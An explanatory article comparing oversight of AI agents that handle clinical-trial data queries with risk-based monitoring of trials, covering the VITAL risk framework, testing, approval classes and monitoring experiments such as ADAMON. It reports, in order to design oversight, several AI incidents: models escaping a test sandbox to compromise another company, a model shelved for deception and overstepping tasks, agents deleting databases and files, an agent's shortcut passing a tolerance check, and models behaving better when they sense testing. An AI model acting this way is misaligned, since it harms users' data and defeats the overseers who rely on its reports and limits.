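| A9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring effort by cost, speed and risk |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules | Updates its feasibility scores as it learns |

The company multiplies the level by three factors:

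R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility and transparency each range from 1.0 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo or hard to explain. Patient impact ranges from 1.0 to 1.5 for indirect effects and effects on eligibility, and is 3.0 for direct care or safety-critical actions. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and above 35 critical. Agents that could affect patients have a minimum risk category, whatever their score. For example, an agent at A7 or above that takes safety-critical actions is always critical.

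The score should reflect both what the planned workflow permits the agent to do (its nominal autonomy) and what the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed (its effective autonomy). The data-query agent may nominally write only to the query log, but if its account can also edit the trial database, its effective autonomy includes changing patients' readings. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI to show that this difference matters. During an internal test of hacking ability, the company's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and compromised infrastructure at another company, Hugging Face.

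### Four examples and one more

Burugupalli and colleagues applied the framework to four uses in drug development. Two are illustrations, and the other two, the epidemiology analysis and the choice of hospitals, are real systems at AstraZeneca, which they describe only in outline to protect commercial secrets. The last column of the table shows the result of repeating the scoring with smaller multipliers.

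| Use | Calculation | Category | With smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology and treatment analysis | 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | 8.8, moderate |
| Choosing hospitals | 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0 = 6.9 | Moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Forecasting enrolment and proposing remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | 17.6, high |

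The category determines how much testing and documentation each system needs, and the system's use determines which tests it gets. In the epidemiology system, a planner splits a research question among components that select patients from databases, run the statistics and write the report. People approve the question, the selection of patients, the analysis plan and the report. The tests include repeated runs, comparison with reference analyses, and attempts to break out of the restricted environment where its code runs.

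Testers would give the system for choosing hospitals past decisions and cases with missing or conflicting data, to see whether its ranking stays stable. The company would run the enrolment system on old trials and count its false and missed alarms. Testers would also check whether the design system presents one design as the best when the ranking depends on how much weight someone gave to cost or to the burden on patients.

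Some of the scores are odd. The epidemiology system can only read its source data, yet it is rated higher than an agent that sends messages to hospitals unprompted, because the ladder counts planning as well as the power to act. The system for choosing hospitals seems to be scored on its nominal autonomy. The explanation for its low level is that it does not act on its rankings, but this leaves out what its tools and passwords would let it do.

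Small judgements can also change an agent's rating considerably. The data-query agent sends and closes queries within set limits, which puts it at A7. Wrongly closed queries get harder to correct as the final analysis approaches, so reversibility might be 1.25. With full logs and an indirect effect on patients, the score is 7 × 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.25, or 10.9, which is high. But the agent could hide a possible side effect by closing the query about the patient who "felt odd on the stairs". An assessor who considers closing such a query a safety-critical action has to classify the agent as critical. The transfer list forbids the agent to close that query, but this doesn't lower the initial score, because VITAL scores risk before taking controls into account.

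Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative, say they did not derive them from data, and suggest that each organisation set its own. That flexibility is also a weakness, because three of the four examples drop a category with the smaller multipliers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to prefer them.

The four applications of VITAL demonstrate how to fill in the framework, but there are no results on whether it catches faulty agents. A planned study of 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA may measure whether independent assessors reach the same risk category, how long a decision takes, and what share of known failures the tests detect. Until there are results, VITAL is best used as a thorough checklist.

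It also comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. AstraZeneca funded the work and has built two of the systems, IQVIA sells trial services, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such systems run on. The only competing interests listed in the paper are those of two contributors who work at AstraZeneca through a staffing firm. The companies' experience is useful, but the planned study would be more convincing if outsiders ran it.

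### What more testing can and cannot establish

An agent is far easier to test than a CRO. A sponsor cannot ask a CRO's staff to run the same trial 300 times, but the CRO can give its agent 300 replies from hospitals that each mention a possible side effect. If the agent misses none, the CRO can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%, because an agent that misses 1% of replies would handle all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies without a miss. The agent could process those overnight, and the CRO could run each one several times to see whether the answer varies.

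Finding the replies is harder because remarks about side effects are rare in data queries, and experts have to label each one correctly. PIC/S advises against using generated test data, such as cases written by a language model, unless the CRO can fully justify them.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles the real work. Bhandari describes a case in which it did not. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify manufacturing problems by risk, and its quality team approved each classification. When the company compared the results by site, it found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. Some of the problems there should have been, but each classification had looked plausible to the person approving it. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It gave a low or medium score when words such as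 "sterile" were missing, so a larger test at the sterile site would not have revealed the error.

Even when tested on the right cases, an agent may behave differently once it is at work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, warns that agents adapt to context and behave differently when linked to other agents than when tested alone. A capable model might also pick up signs that it is in a test, such as invented patient names or a database with no other users, and behave more carefully. Staff at a CRO also behave well during an audit, but auditors can check records of what they did at other times, which don't exist for a new model version.

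The CRO can create some by letting the agent work alongside its data managers for a few weeks. The agent receives the real replies and drafts decisions, the data managers make the actual ones, and the CRO compares the two. The cases are then realistic, and the test is harder for the agent to recognise. But an agent that only drafts is still not in quite the same position as one that can act, and the evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

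OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing can disqualify a model before it starts work, much as a clinical trial contractor can fail qualification. In September 2026 the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

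The case gives a CRO that had expected to use the new version a reason not to treat a higher version number as evidence of fitness. A model that goes beyond its authorised tasks would be a poor choice for handling queries, even if it read replies well.

The case also leaves the CRO with work to do, because OpenAI was checking its own product against its own standards. ICH lets a sponsor rely on a courier's existing quality system if the system suits the trial, and a similar condition makes sense for a developer's test results. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest four questions to ask before borrowing such evidence:

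- Was the use similar?
- Were the model, tools and permissions the same?
- Has anything changed since?
- Which specific claim does the result support?

A developer's general test for deception might support the claim that the agent will report its actions honestly, but it would not show that the agent can recognise a side effect in a nurse's reply.

### When to qualify again

A sponsor does not audit its CRO again each time a data manager leaves. A model update is a bigger change, closer to replacing the whole data team overnight while keeping the same written procedures. But rerunning a stored set of tests takes much less work than another audit, so the CRO can do it often.

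The sources agree that changes should prompt a fresh look, but they set the bar in different places. ICH asks for validation of changes according to risk, and for periodic review where appropriate. PIC/S would have companies assess every change to the model, the system or the surrounding process, and fully justify any decision not to retest. Burugupalli and colleagues call for revalidation after material changes to a model, its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use. None of them says how much to repeat. For the data-query agent, a reasonable division would be:

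| Change | What the CRO repeats before the agent resumes |
|---|---|
| New model version, even a minor one | All tests, then a period alongside the data managers |
| New instructions | All tests that software can run and score |
| New tool or wider permissions | The risk score, and an attempt at each prohibited action |
| New language, type of hospital or type of query | Tests on cases from the new group |
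| Amended protocol | Tests of every limit or rule that the amendment affects |
| Less human review | A check that the remaining reviewers still catch planted errors |
| No known change | The stored tests, at regular intervals |

The last row is there because a supplier may change a model without telling its customers. The CRO can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version and advance notice of updates, but regular tests would also reveal a change the supplier failed to announce. The check in the row on new groups would have caught the fault in Bhandari's case. After that fault was discovered, the company began to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

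Someone also needs the authority to withdraw approval. Jenkins and colleagues list this among the open questions, along with when a single certification is enough and what evidence justifies a new one. Burugupalli and colleagues offer a partial answer. They recommend keeping a record for each approval that lists which configuration it covers, which claims it depends on and which findings would reopen it. For instance, the CRO could write in advance that one missed side effect in live use suspends the agent's right to close queries.

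Requalifying too often is also a problem. If every trivial edit to the instructions leads to weeks of review, staff will put off useful updates or stop reporting small ones. Burugupalli and colleagues propose a way to find the right threshold. Researchers would make a set of changes to an agent, some important and some trivial, and ask assessors to apply VITAL before and after each one without telling them which kind it was. If the framework is good, its testing requirements would increase after changes that raise the risk and stay the same after trivial ones.

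## Matching monitoring to risk

Once the CRO has passed its checks and the trial has begun, the sponsor has to find out whether the work is going well. Under current rules, sponsors should concentrate on mistakes that could harm a patient or change the trial's conclusion. Comparing every number from every hospital with the patients' charts would be slow and expensive, and most of the errors monitors found would make no difference to the result.

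### Away from checking everything

Companies used to do a great deal of source data verification, which means comparing reported data with the original records. According to FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), companies running major trials typically sent monitors to each hospital every four to eight weeks, partly because they believed that FDA preferred frequent visits and verification of every entry. Universities and government agencies did much less, and some visited a hospital only once every two or three years. Regulators had relied on large heart attack trials that had no regular visits.

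FDA wrote the guidance partly to correct that belief, arguing that some errors matter far more than others. Occasional random errors in recording patients' ages hardly change a trial's result, but a few errors in the main outcome, or a failure to report a rare but serious side effect, can change it a lot. FDA therefore told sponsors to identify the critical data and processes, assess the risks to them, and write a monitoring plan around those risks. It also encouraged more central monitoring, in which staff check the accumulated data remotely.

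The agency acknowledged that there was little data showing that any monitoring method, including on-site visits, worked better than another. It said it was relying partly on its own experience with inspections and applications.

The international guideline has since moved in the same direction. In 2013, FDA read the version then in force as allowing sponsors to rely entirely on central monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. ICH's third revision allows central monitoring to add to site visits, reduce them or "be used on its own".

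### Building a monitoring plan

Sections 3.10 and 3.11.4 of the guideline describe how to turn a list of concerns into a plan. The sponsor starts with the factors critical to quality, which are the features of the trial that matter most for participants' rights and safety and for reliable results. In the blood pressure trial, these would include accurate readings, valid consent and complete follow-up.

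The sponsor then asks what could go wrong with each, including in its computer systems and in the CRO's work. It rates every risk by how likely the problem is, how easily somebody would detect it, and how much damage it would do. The ratings below are invented.

| What could go wrong | Likelihood | Ease of detection | Impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take readings before the patient has rested | High | Low | High | Training, and an early visit at which staff demonstrate the procedure |
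| A patient enters without valid consent | Low | High | High | Check the consent of every patient |
| Patients miss the final reading | Medium | High | High | A limit on missing readings, checked centrally every week |
| Staff enter the wrong body weight | Medium | Medium | Low | An automatic query when the value is implausible |

Neither ICH nor FDA gives a formula for combining the three ratings. Detectability is the easiest to neglect. A missing reading is obvious in the database, but a reading taken too early looks like any other number. A monitor who compared it with the chart would find 152 in both places, so more source data verification would not reduce this risk. Sometimes the best response is to change the protocol instead of monitoring. FDA suggests doing this to remove the source of a risk, and here the sponsor could supply cuffs that wait five minutes before they inflate.

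For some risks the sponsor sets an acceptable range in advance and investigates if the trial goes outside it. Suppose the sponsor will accept up to 5% of final readings missing, and of the first 200 patients to reach their final visit, 14 (7%) have no reading. The sponsor now has to work out whether the cause is systemic and whether to act. If nine of the 14 come from two hospitals, it might send a monitor to both. If the 14 are spread over a dozen hospitals, the protocol may allow too few days for the visit, and inspecting the hospitals one by one would waste time.

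The plan also has to specify where each check takes place. A visit gives monitors a sense of how carefully a hospital works and whether the investigator really supervises the staff. Visits are most useful early in a trial, or when the outcome depends on a doctor's judgement. Monitors can often remotely verify objective outcomes, such as deaths or laboratory values, and ICH allows them secure, read-only access to patients' records to do so. Central monitoring works better as data accumulate. It can also show which hospitals need a visit, such as one that reports far fewer side effects than the rest.

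A monitoring plan written before the first patient enrols will be wrong in places. Earlier FDA guidance left open whether sponsors could monitor only the risks they rated both important and likely. In *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023), FDA says they should also watch for unlikely problems with serious consequences and for problems nobody foresaw, and revise the plan when they find some. FDA also wants the plan to explain why the sampled records are representative and to specify which findings require immediate escalation. When a monitor finds an important problem at one hospital, the sponsor should have a way to determine whether other hospitals have it too.

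### The German scheme, K1 to K3

ICH and FDA do not say how many visits or charts are enough. In 2009 a group of German researchers published a scheme that does, and FDA cited it in 2013. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested a version of it in 11 university-led trials, where it did about as well as full checking (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*).

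The scheme first puts the whole trial into one of three classes:

- K3, low risk: the treatment is about as risky as standard care, the trial has no other risk indicators, and its procedures are simple, with an outcome that staff can assess easily and reliably. One example compared sewing with stapling to close an opening in the bowel.
- K1, high risk: the treatment is markedly riskier than standard care, or it is somewhat riskier and the trial has other risk indicators as well.
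- K2, intermediate risk: everything else, such as a trial of hydrocortisone to prevent septic shock.

In K1, monitors check nearly everything. In K2, a monitor visits each hospital after it has recruited one or two patients. The monitor judges whether the hospital has "noticeable problems", considering how well it follows the protocol and whether it has enough staff. The trial's project manager confirms the judgement, and they repeat the assessment every year. The result determines how much checking the hospital gets.

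| | K2, noticeable problems | K2, no noticeable problems | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular visits | About three a year or more | About one a year or more | One in total |
| Patient exists and has consented | All patients | All patients | All patients recruited so far |
| Key data | At least 50% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients recruited so far |
| Every data entry | One patient | One patient | None |

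In every class, a warning from central monitoring can trigger an extra visit.

The blood pressure trial would be in K2 if the new drug is somewhat riskier than standard treatment and there are no other risk indicators. Its 40 hospitals have an average of 15 patients each. If ten hospitals have noticeable problems, the scheme requires at least 60 regular visits a year, compared with between 260 and 520 under the old habit of visiting every four to eight weeks. Monitors would verify key data for about 170 of the 600 patients but still check every patient's consent.

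A random sample of three patients out of 15 will miss most rare mistakes. If staff made a particular mistake with only one patient, the sample would find it 20% of the time. If they made it with eight patients, the chance would be about 92%. The scheme is much better at finding repeated mistakes, such as those caused by a nurse misreading the protocol, than isolated slips. Checking every entry for one patient can also expose repeated mistakes in data that nobody had marked as important.

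### Three classes of action for an agent

A clinical trial can have a single risk class because its risks stay roughly similar from day to day. An AI agent may make a hundred harmless lookups and then take one irreversible step, so it makes more sense to classify each action by risk.

Engineers have proposed several such schemes, most with three levels. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent may search and read freely while the system keeps a log. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. For high-risk, costly or irreversible actions, the agent waits for approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has similar top and bottom levels, but at the middle level a server checks the action, so control does not depend on somebody reading a notice in time. This seems better for the data-query agent,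 because its data manager will often be in a meeting or asleep.

A version for this agent, with sampling rates taken from K2, might look like this:

| Class | Example | What the CRO checks | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a patient's coded blood pressure data | Whether the agent has permission, and whether its pattern of access is unusual | Access software; the data manager reads a weekly summary | Permission before each act, patterns afterwards |
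| Drafting | Write a query, or mark one as ready to close | Every draft against fixed rules, plus a random 20% against the hospital's full reply, rising to 50% after noticeable problems | Software checks the rules, a data manager the sample | After the agent writes the draft and before it takes effect |
| Irreversible external action | Answer a nurse's question in the agent's own words | The exact message, its recipient and the evidence behind it | A named data manager who can refuse or change it | Before every act |

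Reading is low risk only when the agent's permissions are narrow. If the agent opened the list showing who gets the drug and shared what it found, nobody could undo the disclosure. Closing a query counts as drafting as long as a data manager can reopen it, but it belongs in the strictest class just before the statisticians receive the data.

Sending a query is awkward too, because nobody can unsend a message, but approving each one would defeat the purpose of the agent. The CRO could approve a fixed wording once, with blanks for the patient's code, the visit and the type of entry, and have software check that each message matches it. An unnecessary query would then take a nurse a minute to handle. The fixed wording would also enforce the ban on suggesting a value, because it has no blank for one.

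Software outside the agent should assign each action's risk class, according to the tool the agent calls and the data it touches. If the agent classified its own actions, a mistake about what an action does would also remove the check on it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do, and applies absolute prohibitions before anything else. It also notes that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

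The percentages from K2 do not carry over well to agents. At a hospital with 15 patients, 20% means three charts, but if an agent drafts 5,000 queries a week, the data manager would have to read 1,000. A fixed number makes more sense because the chance of catching an error depends mainly on how many drafts the reviewer reads, and very little on how many the agent wrote. About 300 random drafts, the same number that could expose a 1% miss rate in testing, are enough whether the agent wrote 5,000 or 50,000, provided the reviewer recognises an error on seeing it.

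The CRO could also set acceptable ranges for the agent. If the agent normally closes 70% of queries after the hospital's first reply, a range of 60% to 80% would be a reasonable start. A jump to 92% might mean that hospitals had started answering more clearly, or that a model update had made the agent less careful. Software could check the figure every hour, while a sponsor might review a trial's ranges once a month.

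K2 also lets a hospital earn lighter monitoring through good work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is sensible for drafting, provided that a new model version starts again from the stricter level. It is much less convincing for irreversible actions because, as Holmström argues, success at one step is weak evidence about the next. FDA's advice to keep watching unlikely but serious risks also applies to these actions.

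*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and suggests that a system could learn its approval thresholds from the user, so that if somebody always approves web searches, it stops asking. This is harmless for web searches, but for consequential actions it would give more freedom to agents whose supervisors click "approve" without reading.

### Fieldwork on overseeing agents

Few researchers have watched people supervise agents in ordinary work. Passi and Singh (2026) did so at a computational biology laboratory, where a team gives coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, typical research tasks and asks whether scientists would accept how the agents did them. The research institute Data & Society published their report, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July. Passi and Singh distinguish between post-hoc auditing, which reconstructs an agent's work afterwards; real-time monitoring;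 and steering, which sets the agent's instructions and limits before it starts.

In their example of post-hoc auditing, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

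Checking the agent's results against an acceptable range would have missed this too, because the result was fine. This is a good reason to copy K2's rule of checking one patient completely, and to have someone regularly read a few of the agent's trajectories from start to finish. Reading them takes time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

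For real-time monitoring, the laboratory's lead researcher showed a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, a person can see in a second that something has gone wrong in the analysis. But the plot would not reveal every error. For example, the programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one respectively, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

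This case illustrates what a useful signal might look like, but it is not evidence that a person can keep up with an agent at full speed, because the team did not watch its agents live. For the data-query agent, a comparable signal would be a running list of queries the agent is about to close even though the hospital's reply contains more than a number and a reason, such as the remark about the stairs.

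In the steering case, the scientists had to decide how much to tell the agent. With sparse instructions, it had to choose a method itself, which made its wrong assumptions visible. The scientists worried that detailed instructions would give it the solution. In one small comparison, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but with detailed ones it used more tokens and so cost more. The choice is easier for the CRO, because it wants correct queries and has no reason to make the job hard.

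Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. For example, a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The cases they present support this conclusion, but come from one laboratory and from test tasks, and do not include the rates at which reviewers caught or missed failures. Passi and Singh also argue that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent, which is another reason to be cautious about relaxing approval requirements.

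### Records of everything, and harm in seconds

Agents are easier to monitor thoroughly than hospitals. A monitor at a hospital sees mainly what the staff wrote down, and they may not have recorded that a patient was still out of breath when the nurse took a reading. A deployer can log every file that an agent opens and every message it sends through its tools. Checking everything is expensive in a trial, but software can check an agent's whole log at little cost against any rule it can apply. Matters of judgement still require a person or another AI model, and a second model may misread something in the same way as the agent did. In 2026, outside testing found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents, so a deployer should test its monitoring before relying on it.

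Timing is a harder problem because trial monitoring mostly finds errors after they happen. If a monitor finds in March that a patient who joined in January never signed a consent form, that patient has been taking the drug for two months. Trials can tolerate such delays partly because many errors can be corrected, and partly because the investigator is close to the patient and can act at once. An agent deployment often has nobody in that position, and the damage can be complete before anyone looks. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. These press accounts of single incidents show how little time a supervisor may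 have, but not how common such incidents are.

Acceptable ranges tolerate some failures by design, which works for missing readings because a trial can survive a few. A company may not survive even one deleted database, so it needs a barrier that stops the deletion in advance instead of an acceptable range. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes that European legal duties are not met by reviewing an irreversible action afterwards if the action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after the act as "notification rather than control".

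Developers publish much more about how they record an agent's actions than about how they can stop them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public sources on agent systems, most of them research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where in the process a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. They chose sources rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Still, a client that relied on public documents would usually learn that an agent keeps a log, but not whether anything stops it before it deletes a file.

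The weakness of a barrier is the person who operates it. If the data manager needs two minutes to judge a request, 300 requests a day would take ten hours, and the manager would soon start approving them without reading. The strictest class therefore has to stay small. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved research question. To limit delays, *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the held action, so the agent could continue with 39 hospitals while the data manager considers a message to the fortieth.

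The CRO can also check whether its approvers are paying attention. Many sponsors send a supervisor on some monitoring visits to check the monitor's work, a practice FDA described in 2013. For an agent, the CRO could add a few faulty requests to the data manager's queue each week and count how many the data manager rejects. The software would block these requests even if the data manager approved them. If the data manager approves most of them, the CRO should send fewer requests to that queue or assign more people to it before letting the agent do anything else irreversible.

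## What experiments on trial monitoring found

FDA had little evidence to draw on when it advised sponsors in 2013 to focus their checks on the most important risks. Several research groups have since published experiments comparing heavier and lighter checking in real trials. Anyone who deploys an AI agent must also decide how much of its work a person should read.

### The ADAMON experiment

Brosteanu and colleagues tested the German monitoring scheme in a study called ADAMON, for "risk-adapted monitoring". They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to one of two methods. At 104 sites, monitors verified every data entry for every patient. At the other 109, they followed the scheme, with fewer visits and checks on only a sample of patients. The researchers assigned whole sites rather than individual patients because a monitor who finds a mistake retrains the staff, which affects every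 patient at the site.

Independent auditors then visited 156 of the sites and examined 1,618 patients' files. Nearly all the sites they left out had recruited fewer than three patients. The auditors usually worked in pairs, used a written manual for each trial, and did not know which monitoring method a site had received. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events, such as emergency hospital admissions. The audit measured the problems that remained after monitoring, so a consent form that a site had corrected after a monitor's visit did not count as a violation.

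The auditors recorded 2,456 major findings, and 996 patients (62%) had at least one. The share was 64% at the extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others, but these totals are a poor comparison because the share ranged from 18% to 99% across trials. When Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial, the two methods produced almost equal results. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits per patient and 2.7 times as many hours on site as the other method.

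### How a non-inferiority test works

A study that finds no difference between two methods may simply have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority study guards against this. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept in return for a cheaper or easier method. They then calculate a confidence interval from the results, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. They call the new method non-inferior only if the worst effect in that range is better than the margin.

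ADAMON measured the effect on the logit scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of patients with a major finding. The log-odds scale makes it easier to combine trials with very different error rates. The margin was 0.60, so lighter monitoring could multiply the odds of a major finding by up to 1.8 and still pass. The estimated effect was −0.04, very slightly in favour of lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. Lighter monitoring passed because the upper end of that interval is well below the margin.

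### How far the ADAMON result reaches

The margin of 0.60 looks less reasonable in hindsight, because major findings were far more common than planned for. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected 5% to 10% of patients to have one, and in that range the margin allows a rise from 7% to 12%. At the actual rate of 62%, it would allow a rise to about 75%, which few sponsors would tolerate.

The result was more precise than the margin required. An effect of 0.33 is at most 8.2 percentage points, whatever the starting rate. A sponsor can therefore rely on ADAMON if it would accept 10 extra patients in every 100 with a major finding, but not if it would accept only five.

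The researchers also left out high-risk trials, because the German scheme requires almost as much checking for them as the extensive method does. ADAMON therefore provides no evidence for light checking where mistakes are most dangerous. It doesn't support checking only a sample of an AI agent's irreversible actions instead of approving each one.

Another weakness is that the main measure counted a patient with a misdated signature the same as a patient with an unreported serious adverse event. Of the 292 findings about consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature. Including so many minor lapses in the total could easily hide a difference in the most serious errors.

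The share of patients with a late or missing report of a serious adverse event was the same under both methods, at about 18%. But the site had never reported the event in 50 of 162 such cases under lighter monitoring (31%), compared with 23 of 128 under extensive monitoring (18%). Brosteanu and colleagues take this as some evidence that monitors got sites to file late reports of events that would otherwise have gone unreported. The figures are not adjusted for differences between sites, but they suggest that extensive monitoring had a safety benefit.

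Lighter monitoring did about as well as the heavier method, but neither seems to have prevented many mistakes. Patients who joined a site later did not consistently have fewer findings than earlier ones, even though monitors had visited in the meantime. Brosteanu and colleagues blamed much of this on complicated or ambiguous rules in trial protocols, and noticed that some sponsors reacted weakly to their monitors' reports.

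### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health care research, published *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* in 2021. It covers ADAMON and seven other studies. The reviewers sorted the studies into five comparisons and rated how certain they were of the evidence.

| Comparison | Studies | Main result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or extensive visits | 2 | Major findings in 1.03 times as many patients with risk-based visits (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33) | Moderate |
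| Visits to sites that central monitoring had flagged, or to other sites | 2 | Major findings 1.83 times as often at flagged sites (0.51 to 6.55) | Low |
| Annual visits or none, with central and local checks in both groups | 1 | Major findings in 6.4% of participants with visits and 3.8% without | Moderate |
| Full SDV, or targeted or remote SDV | 2 | Targeted checks left errors in 1.47% of the data; remote checks showed little difference from checks on site | Low or very low |
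| An opening visit to every site, or only on request | 1 | No difference in recruitment or follow-up | Very low |

The first row combines ADAMON with a French study, OPTIMON, whose result was less favourable to light checking. Klatte, the review's lead author, gives the details in a doctoral thesis that reprints the review. OPTIMON analysed 759 participants at 68 sites. Of the participants under risk-based monitoring, 40% had a major problem that nobody had corrected, compared with 34% under full checking. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 11%, but the confidence limit reached 22%, so they could not show that lighter monitoring was non-inferior. This does not prove that lighter monitoring was worse, since the study was fairly small.

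OPTIMON's results by type of error are more informative than its total. Major eligibility problems affected 12% of participants under lighter monitoring and 6% under full checking, while consent problems affected 7% and 10%, respectively. A likely reason for the lower rate of consent problems under lighter monitoring is that staff checked consent forms remotely before patients enrolled, when they could still correct them. A lighter check can apparently work better than a thorough one if it happens early enough.

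In the third row, visited sites had more major findings, probably because the visits revealed problems that went unnoticed elsewhere, not because they made the trials worse. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (2020) describes the experiment, which took place inside an HIV trial called START and covered 4,371 participants. Researchers randomly assigned 99 sites to annual visits and 97 to none. Monitors made 469 visits, and 6.4% of participants at the visited sites had a major finding, compared with 3.8% at the others. Unlike ADAMON, START had no independent audit afterwards to count what each group had missed.

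The visits were most useful for finding eligibility errors, which were identified in 12 participants at visited sites and one at the others. There was no fraud in either group, and follow-up of the consent problems found no one who had joined without proper consent. The visits cost just over $2 million, including $790,467 for travel. If the visited sites would otherwise have had the same 3.8% rate of problems as the others, the visits exposed problems in about 55 additional participants, at roughly $37,000 each. The researchers judged that the visits were of limited value to START.

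Many of the problems that monitors find on visits are in paperwork. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017) counted 2,961 findings from 214 visits organised by the University Hospital Basel. Of these, 49% concerned patients' rights, mostly faults in consent forms, and 46% concerned administrative matters, such as missing CVs. Only 32 findings (1%) concerned patients' safety, and three led to a change in a data point. The study was not an experiment, and visit reports often left out mistakes that staff corrected on the spot. The researchers also interviewed three monitors, who saw the advantages of risk-based monitoring but feared that infrequent visits would miss systematic errors.

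Central monitoring could in principle let trial staff send monitors only to the sites that need them. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this in three cancer trials. They paired each of 42 visits to sites with several warning signs with a visit to a similar site that had few or none. Monitors found a new major or critical problem on 88% of visits to the sites with several warning signs and 81% of visits to the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

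The gap was wider when the researchers excluded failures to renew patients' consent, which usually concerned minor updates about side effects. Of the sites with enough warning signs to prompt a visit, 86% had a serious problem, compared with 60% of the other sites. A deployer could likewise use alarms to decide where to read more of an agent's work, but should keep sampling the work that raises no alarm.

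Lighter checking can also shift work rather than reduce it. In one study in the fourth row, verifying only key data took monitors 140 hours, compared with 317 hours for verifying everything, and saved €5,841. But the unchecked entries led to 587 more data queries, which cost €8,922 to handle, so the lighter method cost more overall. Klatte suggests that inexperience with the new method may explain part of the increase. A CRO that reads fewer of its agent's drafts should count the time that nurses and data managers spend on the extra mistakes.

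### What $6.1 million of checking changed

The I-SPY COVID trial, which tested 11 treatments in 1,111 patients severely ill with COVID-19, provided an unusual chance to measure what source data verification adds. Because the pandemic kept monitors out of hospitals, the sponsor concentrated on getting the data right at the start. Site staff completed a short daily checklist of likely complications, and software at some sites copied laboratory results directly from hospital records. A group of intensive care doctors met weekly to review deaths and other serious events.

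After all the treatment groups had closed, a US government funder asked for traditional verification of part of the data. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked 340,532 data fields for 333 patients, and 1,234 fields (0.36%) changed. The recorded day of recovery changed for nine patients, by a median of two days, but no patient's outcome changed from recovery to death or the reverse. Monitors also found two adverse events that sites had not recorded anywhere, a mild heart attack and a serious bleed. The investigators did not attribute either event to a trial drug.

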